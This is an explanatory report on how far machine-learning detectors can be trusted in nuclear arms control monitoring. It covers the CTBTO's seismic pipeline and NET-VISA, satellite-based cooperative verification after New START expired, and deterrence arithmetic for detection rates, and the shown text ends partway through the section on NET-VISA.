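# Can machine learning monitoring tools be trusted when monitored parties can adapt?

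## How treaty monitoring works and where machine learning enters

Arms control treaties limit or ban certain weapons and military activities, and the states that join them want to know whether the others comply. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data about what a treaty party does. Verification is the wider process in which states use monitoring, inspections and judgement to decide whether that party complies. For example, a seismometer recording of a tremor is monitoring data, which a government might use in reaching the verification judgement that the tremor came from a banned explosion. The monitored party is the state being checked, and it may change its behaviour in response.

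Monitoring methods differ from treaty to treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nonproliferation treaties require states to declare their nuclear material, which international inspectors then check with measurements and surveillance at the declared sites. Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, relied at first on each side's satellites, and some later ones added declarations and on-site inspections. Diplomats call a state's satellites and other remote sensors its national technical means. Test bans depend mainly on sensors that detect the waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion.

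The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the easiest case to follow from end to end because every member state can see the same data. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty, runs a worldwide sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), and a processing centre, the International Data Centre (IDC). The IDC may screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and its bulletin must show numerically how far each event meets the screening criteria. Member states decide what an event was and whether it broke the treaty. Under the treaty text that CTBTO (2023) published, the IDC's products are "without prejudice to final judgements" about the nature of any event.

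### From sensor to government

When the ground shakes, the waves reach several seismic stations at different times, and the stations send their recordings to Vienna. Other IMS stations detect sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Construction continues. The last infrasound station the United States was responsible for, in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October 2026, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

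The data then goes to a detector, meaning any software that turns sensor data or images into a flag, a score or a listed event. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes two stages for seismic and acoustic data. Software first searches each station's recording for relevant signals, then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. The second stage is much harder. If the software groups unrelated signals, it lists an event that never happened.

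The IDC sends member states automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, each drawing on more stations than the last. Human analysts then review the six-hour list, called SEL3, and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days of the event.

Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, found that expert analysts had rejected more than 58% of the automatically generated events in their dataset. The automatic grouping considered only the stations that detected something, while analysts also check which stations should have recorded an event of that size and location but did not. A missing signal at such a station is good evidence that the event is false. An entry on the automatic list is only a claim that something happened at a certain place and time, so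 removing it takes analysts' time but has no diplomatic consequences.

Seismic and acoustic data can locate an event and suggest whether people caused it, but they cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear. The IDC needs radioactive particles or gas for that, and these may take days or weeks to drift to a station. A reviewed radionuclide report comes out about three days after a station collects its sample. Analysts then run weather models backwards to estimate where the material came from.

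The data go from Vienna to governments. Many states have a national data centre, often an earthquake institute or a radiation agency, that analyses the data itself, and a state may add findings from its satellites and other national technical means. States without such a centre can get software and training from the CTBTO, though they presumably rely more on the Vienna bulletin than countries with their own seismologists and satellites do.

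The last step is diplomatic. A state with a concern may ask another to explain an event, and the other has 48 hours to answer. The concerned state may also request an on-site inspection, citing IMS data, national technical means or both. An Executive Council of 51 states must decide within 96 hours, and approval takes at least 30 votes. Inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. If the problem persists, the treaty's members can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations. These powers begin only when the treaty enters into force.

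### Where machine learning does part of the sorting

Machine learning programs derive their rules from examples instead of relying on a programmer to write every rule. In treaty monitoring, they mostly process sensor data before it reaches analysts, because there is more of it than people can read.

The current example of machine learning in seismic monitoring is NET-VISA, the IDC's program for grouping station detections into events. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues report in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC* that IDC staff have used it as an additional scanner since January 2018. According to the CTBTO, its expert body on verification approved NET-VISA's event list in 2025 as the new starting point for the analysts' review.

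Inspectors use footage from cameras inside nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and most of it shows nothing of interest. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool, now entering use in the European Union's Euratom safeguards, that cuts the number of events for manual review by 98%. The centre, which built the tool, says it still catches everything that matters. In *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, also credits AI with faster review of surveillance footage and better analysis of safeguards data.

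Satellite imagery is not one of the four IMS technologies, although the treaty names satellite monitoring as something its members might examine and add later. For now, governments and outside researchers provide the images. Open Nuclear Network, a research group, presented work on using satellite imagery to detect nuclear tests at the CTBTO's 2025 science conference, according to its *ONN at CTBTO Science and Technology Conference 2025*. Analysts who apply machine learning to these images usually use it to find objects, or changes between two dates, and pass the likely ones to a person.

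### How detectors go wrong

A false alarm is a flag raised where there is no violation, or where there is no real event at all, as with the listed events that Cohen and colleagues' experts rejected. A missed violation is one that the detector does not flag. Human inspectors can miss violations too. Baker recounts that nuclear safeguards built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

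Many detectors score each case and flag it if the score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, a case that scores 0.67 is flagged and one that scores 0.58 is not. Whoever sets the threshold trades one kind of error against the other, as the invented scores below show.

| Event | What it really was | Score | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violation | 0.92 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
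| B | Mining blast | 0.81 | – | Flag | Flag |
| C | Violation | 0.67 | – | Flag | Flag |
| D | Earthquake | 0.58 | – | – | Flag |
| E | Mining blast | 0.44 | – | – | Flag |
| F | Violation | 0.35 | – | – | Flag |
| G | Earthquake | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| H | Earthquake | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| False alarms | | | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Missed violations | | | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No threshold in the table eliminates both errors, because the mining blast at B outscores two of the violations. Only a detector that separates the cases better, or a second source of evidence, would help. The table also makes monitoring look easier than it is, because three of its eight events are violations and real violations are much rarer.

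The base rate is the share of screened events that are real violations. For example, one violation in 100,000 screened events is a base rate of 0.001%. When the rate is that low, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the detector is rarely wrong.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it receives in use. It can happen without anyone intending it, as when a program trained on earthquakes in one region receives signals that have passed through different rock in another. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err. For example, changes too faint to see can cause a model to label a photograph of a bus as an ostrich. An adaptive opponent chooses actions based on how the detector or its defence works, like a spammer who rewords messages after seeing which ones a filter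 blocked.

### Why a treaty detector is unlike a spam filter

Spam filters work tolerably well against opponents who constantly adapt. Treaty monitoring is harder, partly because the events it looks for have a much lower base rate. A mail provider can learn from millions of confirmed examples of spam, but nuclear tests are now very rare. The IMS detected all of North Korea's declared tests, as CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* notes, but there have been only six, and North Korea had not signed the treaty that bans them. Nearly all other seismic events are earthquakes or ordinary blasts. Some of those blasts are large enough to be confused with nuclear tests, so the treaty provides for states to give voluntary notice of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more.

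The opponent is also different, because a state can assign its own seismologists, satellite engineers and computer scientists to evading detection, and it may belong to the organisation that runs the detector. The treaty requires the CTBTO's technical staff to give any party, on request, the techniques they use to process and analyse the data. States need this access because they can hardly judge events using software they aren't allowed to examine, but it also gives a would-be violator a legal way to study the detector.

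A misread signal can lead one government to accuse another, which is more serious than a wrongly blocked email. Such an accusation may rest on little data. On 17 February 2026, the US official Christopher Yeaw cited seismic signals of magnitude 2.75, recorded on 22 June 2020 near China's Lop Nur test site, to support a US allegation that China had tested a nuclear device. China called the allegation baseless and accused Washington of "fabricating a pretext" to resume its own tests, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

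On the same day, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level from which the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear test. An earlier statement from CTBTO (2026) puts that level at roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. CTBTO added that nobody could assess the cause with confidence from these data alone. Data from other civilian seismic networks are also inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Six years on, the public evidence is not enough to determine whether the signal came from a test or something innocent.

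### The treaties in December 2026

New START, the last agreement limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear arms, expired on 5 February 2026, as Daily Sabah reported. It combined satellite monitoring with declarations and on-site inspections. Both sides still have their satellites, but neither has a treaty right to receive the other's declarations or inspect its sites.

The test-ban treaty is not in force. The Arms Control Association notes that it had 188 signatures by October 2026 and that its monitoring network and data centre operate provisionally. Entry into force requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its annex, and nine ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, as Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical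 standoffs* recounts. Until all nine ratify, no state can invoke the treaty to demand an explanation within 48 hours or to send inspectors to Lop Nur. President Trump has responded to the allegations against China, and similar ones against Russia, by threatening to resume US testing. Safeguards inspections under the nonproliferation treaties continue, with machine learning assisting inspectors who can still visit the site.

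### Three views on relying on detectors

Some people think remote, automated systems can do much of the monitoring, especially if each party agrees to make its weapons visible to the other's satellites. Others think software should flag possible events and people should decide what they were. The most sceptical think a capable state will eventually defeat any detector it can study.

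## The view that remote, automated monitoring can replace much inspection

Russia opposes regular American inspections of its missile bases, and since New START expired no treaty obliges it to accept them. Supporters of remote monitoring argue that satellites, with software to sort the images, could do most of the inspectors' work if both sides cooperated. *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It was written by Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. They published it about three months before New START expired. They meant their proposal as an interim arrangement, which Korda has called "plan B", and would like inspectors to return once relations allow it.

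### The proposal

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year to check the other's declarations. Morić and Korda propose keeping the limits, resuming the exchanges of data and notifications, and dropping the inspections. Both parties would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, a commitment the United States and the Soviet Union first made in 1972.

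The core of the scheme is what Morić and Korda call cooperative technical means, in which each party deliberately makes its weapons visible to the other's satellites. START I, a 1991 US-Soviet treaty, set a precedent by obliging each side to display mobile launchers and heavy bombers in the open when the other asked. Morić and Korda would go further and have the parties open missile silos and submarine hatches, and even uncover the front ends of missiles, as satellites pass.

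| Weapons | What the owner would do | What satellites could show | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Open the silo door in a time window the other side picks | Whether the silo holds a missile | Whether the object inside is genuine |
| Missiles on submarines | Open the hatches in port | Which launch tubes hold missiles | A missile canister and a protective seal can look alike |
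| Heavy bombers | Paint codes that satellites can read | Number, type and base | Which aircraft of a mixed type can carry nuclear weapons |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them and display them at their base | How many are at the base | How many are out on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Remove the nose cover as a satellite passes | The number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads | Whether each cone holds a warhead or is a decoy |
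| Warheads in storage | Stop undeclared traffic and put obstacles at the doors | Signs of vehicles coming and going | Movements of a few weapons |

Much depends on how sharp the images are. Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps in a commercial photograph of open submarine hatches, taken at a resolution of 30 centimetres, were missile canisters or water seals. Government satellites take sharper images. In August 2019 President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, from which outside analysts worked out that American reconnaissance satellites can resolve 10 centimetres or less. Morić and Korda think images of that quality could show whether a silo is loaded, if the weather is good and the silo's owner cooperates.

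Satellites must also pass often enough to catch a missile being loaded. A 2000 study by Sandia National Laboratories estimated that loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so the monitoring side needs pictures more often than that. Morić's simulations suggest that commercial satellites alone already meet this requirement. A government can also publish commercial pictures to support an accusation without revealing what its own satellites can detect.

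Machine learning has a fairly modest role in the proposal. Algorithms would count aircraft at air bases and alert people to unusual activity around warhead stores, but people would still examine the findings and decide what to ask the other side. The proposal depends more on the cooperation of the state being monitored. When one state watches another without its help, an image that shows no weapon may mean that the weapon isn't there or that the watcher failed to find it. With cooperation, a state that has declared a missile in a particular silo must show it on request. If it can't or won't, the other side has grounds for complaint, however well or badly the monitoring software works. Morić and Korda point out that on-site inspections rarely uncovered direct violations either, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of a violation.

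This reasoning covers only the weapons a state has declared, which is the weakness Baker found in nuclear safeguards. Morić and Korda answer that a secret stockpile large enough to matter would need guards, fences, bunkers and vehicles for years, and that analysts have learned to recognise these in satellite images.

They also cite two precedents. In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting missile launchers and bombers. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed its terms until 1986, using satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia stopped participating in New START's verification system, the US State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

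Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring can catch significant violations even without cooperation. The State Department's finding supports this less than they suggest, because as far as anyone knows there was no large violation to catch, and the department could draw on intercepted communications and human sources as well as satellites. In the same assessment, the department said that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Launchers are big and stay in view for years, but adding a warhead doesn't change the outside of a missile.

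### Counting bombers from orbit

Bombers are the easiest case because New START counted each operational heavy bomber as one launcher with one warhead, whatever it carried. Anyone who can count the aircraft therefore also knows how many warheads the treaty assigned to them, without looking inside.

The process would begin with radar satellites, which watch the base day and night in any weather. They use synthetic aperture radar, which sends out microwave pulses, records the echoes from many points along the satellite's path and combines them into one sharp image. An algorithm then finds the aircraft in each image, sorts them by type and counts them. Morić and Korda illustrate this step with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base south-east of Moscow. Their software marks and classifies the aeroplanes and helicopters there, and comparing successive passes shows which have moved.

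Because radar cannot read painted markings, the system would direct sharper optical satellites to the base when the sky clears to photograph an alphanumeric code on each bomber's wings or fuselage. The code would refer to a record of the aircraft's type, declared base and history, which both parties would keep in a shared database. Remote inspectors would compare the codes with the declarations to check that each bomber is where it should be and has not stayed abroad longer than the agreement allows.

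Suppose a state declares 14 bombers at a base and the algorithm counts 15. Two days later the clouds clear, and an optical image shows 14 aircraft with codes and one large aircraft without one. The extra aircraft may be a tanker that the software mistook for a bomber, or it may be an undeclared bomber. An analyst can probably tell which from the sharper image, and if not, the inspecting state can ask the other state.

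The codes make this kind of error easy to correct. They help less when the software overlooks an aircraft, because nobody has a reason to look again if the count matches the declaration. An analyst who always examined the whole optical image would catch some of these omissions but would save less time. The count also covers only aircraft in the open, so the owner would have to bring any others outside.

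Some distinctions are too fine to see in today's commercial images. The United States has nuclear and non-nuclear versions of its B-52 bomber, and the nuclear version has an extra fin on each side of the fuselage. Each fin is about 30 centimetres long, which is a single pixel in an image with 30-centimetre resolution. Morić and Korda think sharper images could show the fins, especially when a low sun casts long shadows.

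The Dyagilevo images show that software can sort aircraft at a real base, but not how it would perform if the base's commander wanted the count to be wrong. There is a whole field of research on attacks against image detectors.

### What they concede, and their answer

Morić and Korda accept that no satellite can tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy. Satellite images show only the outside of an object, whereas inspectors under New START could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear was non-nuclear.

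They argue that the count is still useful as an upper limit. If a missile's front section holds six cones, it carries at most six warheads, and a state gains little by declaring a decoy to be a warhead. To exceed the limit, a state would have to hide cones or whole missiles, and it would not know in advance which missile the other side would ask to see.

Morić and Korda also accept that satellites would miss some small-scale cheating, such as the movement of a few weapons between stores. A state might pass off the loading of a missile as routine maintenance, and a single picture might not expose the lie. They answer that verification looks for inconsistencies over the long run. A site that needs unusually frequent maintenance is suspicious, and so is a base whose traffic does not match its declarations. To cheat on a large scale, a state would have to keep every hidden site consistent with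 everything it had declared, for years, while the number of satellites overhead grew. They expect that effort to become increasingly expensive. They do not estimate the cost, so readers have to judge the claim by how well states have hidden large projects in the past.

### The record of open-source imagery

The best-known recent test is China's construction of missile silos. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, describes how his colleague Hans Kristensen matched a short Chinese state television film of a military exercise to satellite images and found an unknown training area of 1,000 square kilometres. China was building new types of silo there under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the silos from satellites.

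Other researchers then searched images of northern China for similar domes. Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute in California found the first large field, which The Washington Post reported on 30 June 2021. Korda found the next one, near the city of Hami, and published it with Kristensen on 26 July. Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, described a third on 12 August. Together the three fields had room for about 320 silos, more than double the number Russia operates. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, soon confirmed the finds.

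Software seems to have played little part. Korda describes people who learned a visual sign and then looked for it, and mentions no detection program. The covers meant to hide the silos made them easier to find, because the covers looked like nothing else in the desert.

The case supports Morić and Korda's claim that large-scale silo construction is now nearly impossible to conceal. Digging one American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and a field of a hundred silos needs roads, cranes and years of work. But the search began with a film that China itself had broadcast, and it showed where China was digging, not how many of the holes would ever contain missiles. Such successes are also weak evidence about the failure rate, because nobody outside the governments concerned has a list of the sites that analysts missed.

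The Arms Control Association noted that Open Nuclear Network and the Verification Research, Training and Information Center also used satellite images to show that China had expanded a plant for warhead parts and assembly at Pingtong. Analysts can see changes at allies' bases just as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* traced new security fencing around aircraft shelters at RAF Lakenheath in England, which is preparing to store American nuclear weapons.

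A 2017 experiment shows how much time software can save in this work. In *Rapid Broad Area Search and Detection of Chinese Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained image-recognition programs on known air-defence sites in China, then used them to search about 90,000 square kilometres of the country's south-east, an area the size of Portugal. Analysts who searched all of it by eye needed about 60 hours, while those who checked only the places the software flagged needed 42 minutes on average, with roughly the same accuracy of 90%.

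That result is nine years old, and the target was fairly easy because the launchers at these sites usually stand in a distinctive pattern. The programs also had to learn from many known examples, though newer ones need fewer. *Google Earth AI* (Google, 2025) describes models that can find an object in satellite images from a written description, without first training on examples of it. This matters for arms control because there are few confirmed pictures of most secret weapons sites. Google presented the models mainly as tools for mapping and disaster response, so their accuracy on missile sites remains an open question.

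Software has also made radar more useful. Coherent change detection compares the echoes from two passes over the same ground and marks every spot where the surface has moved. It can reveal tyre tracks that are invisible in an ordinary photograph, and before Russia invaded Ukraine it showed military vehicle tracks in fields near a base at Yelnya. With a longer series of images, analysts can measure movements of a few millimetres, and the IAEA already uses such series to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites between observations. Morić and Korda propose using algorithms to run the same comparison on the roads around warhead stores. They also suggest laying metal chains across those roads, since a passing lorry would move them and wind would not.

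The supply of images has grown too. In 2010 the best affordable commercial images had a resolution of about one metre, enough to see an aircraft on a runway but not to identify its type. Korda reports that several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better, and that others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. People cannot look at that many images, so software has to choose which ones they see. Korda adds that analysts can take years to learn where to look and what to look for. He also worries about manipulated images, which would mislead both people and software.

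### How much detection is enough

Supporters of remote monitoring claim only that it would catch enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk, and simple arithmetic shows when that is true.

Suppose a country gains G if it cheats undetected, loses L if it is caught, and neither gains nor loses if it complies. If the probability of detection is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. The country does better to comply when this value is negative, which happens when d is greater than G/(G+L).

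If G is 1 and L is 4, the threshold is 0.2. If L is 1, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the country finds a way to cut its chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.3.

| Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed to deter | Value of cheating when d = 0.9 | Value of cheating when d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

A detector that has lost two-thirds of its power still deters cheating under the heavy penalty, but under the light one that loss makes cheating worthwhile. A treaty partner who hears that a detector's performance has collapsed therefore needs to know the penalty for cheating before deciding how much to worry.

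The formula holds only if detection leads to a penalty, and in arms control it often doesn't. The accused country can deny everything, the evidence may be secret or ambiguous, and other governments may prefer not to act. If a penalty follows only half of all detections, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, the thresholds double to 0.4 and 1. A fall in the probability of detection from 0.9 to 0.3 then makes cheating worthwhile even with the heavy penalty. With the light penalty, a cheater certain to be detected would still break even on average.

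When Russia openly suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and inspections, which suggests that penalties can be mild. The informal agreement that Morić and Korda prefer would be easier to conclude than a treaty and easier to leave. The main penalty for being caught would probably be that the other side abandoned the limits too. That would matter much less to a country that expects to win an arms race than to one that fears an arms race.

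The formula also sets the gain to zero if the violation is discovered. This is reasonable for extra missiles, which the other side can match once it knows about them, but less so for a secret nuclear test, because the scientists keep what they learned. For such a test, the threshold becomes G/L, which is 0.25 with the heavy penalty and 1 with the light one.

Another difficulty is that d has to be the chance of catching the method a cheater would choose. A detector that finds 90% of violations in a test set might have a much lower chance of catching a state that has studied it. Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own estimate of d. A government that wrongly believes it has found a blind spot will not be deterred, but a cautious one may be if it is unsure what the other side's satellites can see. This is partly why states keep those capabilities secret.

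The size of the violation also matters. Morić and Korda put deployed warheads at 1,770 for the United States and 1,718 for Russia. Ten hidden warheads would add less than 1% to either force, so G is tiny and even weak monitoring may be enough. Several hundred would be worth much more, but hiding them would take far more work, and far more of that work would be visible. Their argument therefore suits limits on large arsenals. It is harder to apply to a state with no nuclear weapons, for which the first ten would be a very large gain, or to a test ban, which a single small explosion would violate.

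Repeated checks can make up for a weak detector. If each check has a 10% chance of exposing a violation, and the checks are independent, three checks give a 27% chance, which passes the 20% threshold, and seven give 52%, which passes the 50% threshold. Eighteen checks, the number of inspections New START allowed in a year, give 85%. Remote checks should be cheaper and less disruptive than visits, so Morić and Korda expect that an agreement could allow more of them.

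Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a disguise works because the software cannot recognise it, the software will probably fail in the same way on every later pass. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance of detection after 18 checks is still 10%. Checks of different kinds, such as radar images, optical images and comparisons with declared data, are less likely to fail together. The claim that inconsistencies accumulate over time is therefore most convincing when the evidence comes from several sources.

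### The case for adequate verification

In 1962 a US government committee unanimously advised President Kennedy to oppose a ban on weapons in space, partly because the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon in orbit. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Kennedy rejected the advice. He questioned whether the country had to insist on inspection "on all subjects" and asked what its own remote systems could detect. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspection of rockets before launch.

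In the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, by contrast, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides could not agree on the number or on how the inspections would work, so they settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Underground testing continued for decades, and supporters of remote monitoring can fairly ask whether a complete ban with three inspections a year would have been safer.

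Later American governments adopted a standard called effective verification. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that this meant the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Small violations may go undetected under this standard. Morić and Korda note that New START's negotiators settled on 18 inspections a year as enough to meet it, and that a different political situation could justify a different number.

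Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon for people working on agreements about AI, warns against planning verification around the worst case. Governments can never fully dismiss the worst case with nuclear weapons, and American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival's abilities can push a government into costly choices, and verification is valuable because it reduces that uncertainty. Panda and McKeon describe its purpose as determining whether a state's observed behavior is consistent with what it agreed to. A system that does this for most of an arsenal reduces fearful speculation, even if it cannot rule out every hidden warhead. They add that the main obstacles to strong verification have been political rather than technical.

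Mark Daley, writing about AI agreements in War on the Rocks in August 2026, is less confident that partial assurance will satisfy anyone. Each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets, but limiting that exposure leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better software makes this worse because it can extract more from the same data than the owner meant to reveal. Morić and Korda think their scheme largely avoids the problem because a satellite hundreds of kilometres up cannot measure a warhead's composition or construction details, and the owner decides what to uncover. They are probably right about the physics, but no number of satellite passes will satisfy a senator who wants certainty about decoys.

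For now, the realistic alternative to remote monitoring is very little monitoring. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had earlier offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a year. Russia's foreign minister said this needed no negotiations, only a statement from Washington, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), that the United States did not take up the offer and wanted a better agreement that included China.

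In late September the Kremlin said arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Cooperative technical means would require much more specific promises than these, including which silo doors to open and when.

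## The view that software should propose and analysts decide

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not the state responsible wants anyone to notice, and the test-ban system's IMS stations record the waves. But the stations also record waves from other sources. Between January 2018 and April 2021, the IDC's software listed more than 160 possible events a day for analysts to review. The analysts saved about 134 events a day, nearly all of them earthquakes.

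The CTBTO has divided this work between software and people since the IDC began routine analysis in 2000. Software proposes events, analysts decide which are real, and governments decide what the real ones were. The argument for this division is that a false event on the software's list takes up some of an analyst's time, while analysts may never see a real event that the software leaves out. The software should therefore list anything plausible and let analysts reject the false events. This works only if analysts have time to check the whole list and some way of finding what is missing from it.

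### From a station's recording to the bulletin

A program first processes the signal from each station separately. It compares the signal's average strength over a short recent period with the average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio jumps. It then measures when the wave arrived, how strong it was and which direction it came from. It also measures the wave's slowness, the time it took to cross a given distance at the station, which helps indicate how far away the wave started.

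Machine learning has been part of this step from the beginning. *Machine learning prospects for automatic SHI processing*, a 2021 talk by Saragiotis, Le Bras and colleagues at the IDC, describes the early system's small neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise patterns from labelled examples. The networks used 15 measurements of each signal at a single station to classify it as noise, a wave that had travelled through the ocean, or one of the two main kinds of seismic wave. These are P waves, which arrive first, and the slower S waves.

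The software then groups the detections into events in three rounds. The first list, issued after one hour, uses only data from the primary seismic stations, which transmit continuously, and the underwater stations. Auxiliary seismic stations send recordings on request, and the IDC requests only the stretches that match events on the first list. The four-hour list adds those recordings and the infrasound data, which arrive late because sound travels slowly through air. The IDC then makes a second round of requests based on this list. The six-hour list, SEL3, adds whatever has arrived since. If the software misses an event in the first hour, the IDC does not request recordings for it, and so may lack the data that would have corrected the omission.

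An analyst who opens SEL3 has to delete artefacts and re-sort signals where the software has split one large earthquake into several events or merged two earthquakes into one. Many arrival times are also slightly wrong. Saragiotis and colleagues found that analysts corrected more than 300,000 of them in 2020, or 73% of all the arrivals the software had picked. Even at ten seconds each, that is about half a year's work for one person.

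Analysts also look for events missing from the list. They use a scanning program that relies on particular stations being sensitive to small events in certain areas. Sometimes they notice a strong signal that is not linked to any event on the list.

Analysts save every event they judge to be real in a Late Event Bulletin, but only those with signals from at least three primary stations and enough usable measurements to reach a set total weight go into the REB, the reviewed bulletin. This rule excludes events with thin evidence and keeps the workload manageable. The number of events grows exponentially as the magnitude falls, which IDC staff gave in 2020 as their reason for not monitoring at lower magnitudes. Relying on people to decide therefore limits how small an event the system can routinely follow up. Small events can matter, as the dispute over the 2020 tremors near Lop Nur shows.

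The IDC uses software again after the review. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* (Villagran-Herrera, Graham and Mialle, 2025) describes how the IDC screens the reviewed events against fixed criteria and lists those not screened out in a shorter bulletin. Governments still receive the longer list, the REB, so a government that distrusts the screening can consult it. The treaty also provides for expert analysis of particular events on request. According to CTBTO, the IDC is preparing software for this analysis that compares a new event's waveform with those of earlier events.

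### Why the older program was hard to tune

A program called Global Association has done the grouping for most of the IDC's history. Seismologists developed it in the 1990s, and it has run since 2001 with only minor changes.

Global Association divides the Earth's surface into cells. For each cell, it identifies detections that could be the first wave to arrive from an event there, then searches the other stations for detections that fit the same event in time, direction, slowness and strength. A group that fits well becomes a candidate event. The program then locates the candidate by successive corrections, using a much improved version of a method published in 1910.

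This search is thorough, but it produces far too many candidate events. Neighbouring cells yield nearly identical events, and several of these events can include the same detection, although it came from only one. The program therefore needs rules for choosing between overlapping candidates. Seismologists wrote these rules from experience. The rules have many settings that are slow and difficult to adjust, presumably because a change that removes false events in one region can delete real ones in another.

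Global Association also does not account for silent stations, so the experts in Cohen and colleagues' study had to do so by hand.

### How NET-VISA weighs the evidence

NET-VISA stands for Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis. Its developers include Nimar Arora of the company Bayesian Logic and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The program starts from the same detections as Global Association but looks for the set of events that best explains all of them together, along with the absence of detections at some stations.

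To do this, the program needs a probability model. The model estimates the chance of an event at a given place from ten years of earthquake records, with some probability added everywhere so that the program does not rule out explosions in places without earthquakes. It also gives the chance that a particular station detects an event of a given size and distance, the likely errors in the station's measurements, and the rate at which each station reports false detections, which are signals that belong to no event. The model also allows for the vibrations that trail behind a real arrival and can look like a new one.

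For errors in time, direction and slowness, NET-VISA uses a formula called the Laplace distribution:

f(x) = (1/2b) · exp(−|x − μ| / b)

Here x is the difference between the measured and predicted values, μ is the usual difference at that station and b is the spread. If μ is zero and b is one second, a signal that arrives three seconds late is about 20 times less likely than one that arrives exactly on time. The program can therefore accept a late signal if the other evidence is good, rather than rejecting every signal past a fixed cut-off.

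NET-VISA learns most of its seismic settings from the analysts' work. The version that went into service in 2018 recalculated them every week from the last 60 days of analyst-reviewed events. If a station became noisier, the new settings would reflect it within weeks. The team chose 60 days after trying several periods and comparing the total weighted error for each, with a false event weighted one tenth as heavily as a missed one. Under that weighting, it is worth giving analysts up to ten false events to delete for each additional real event.

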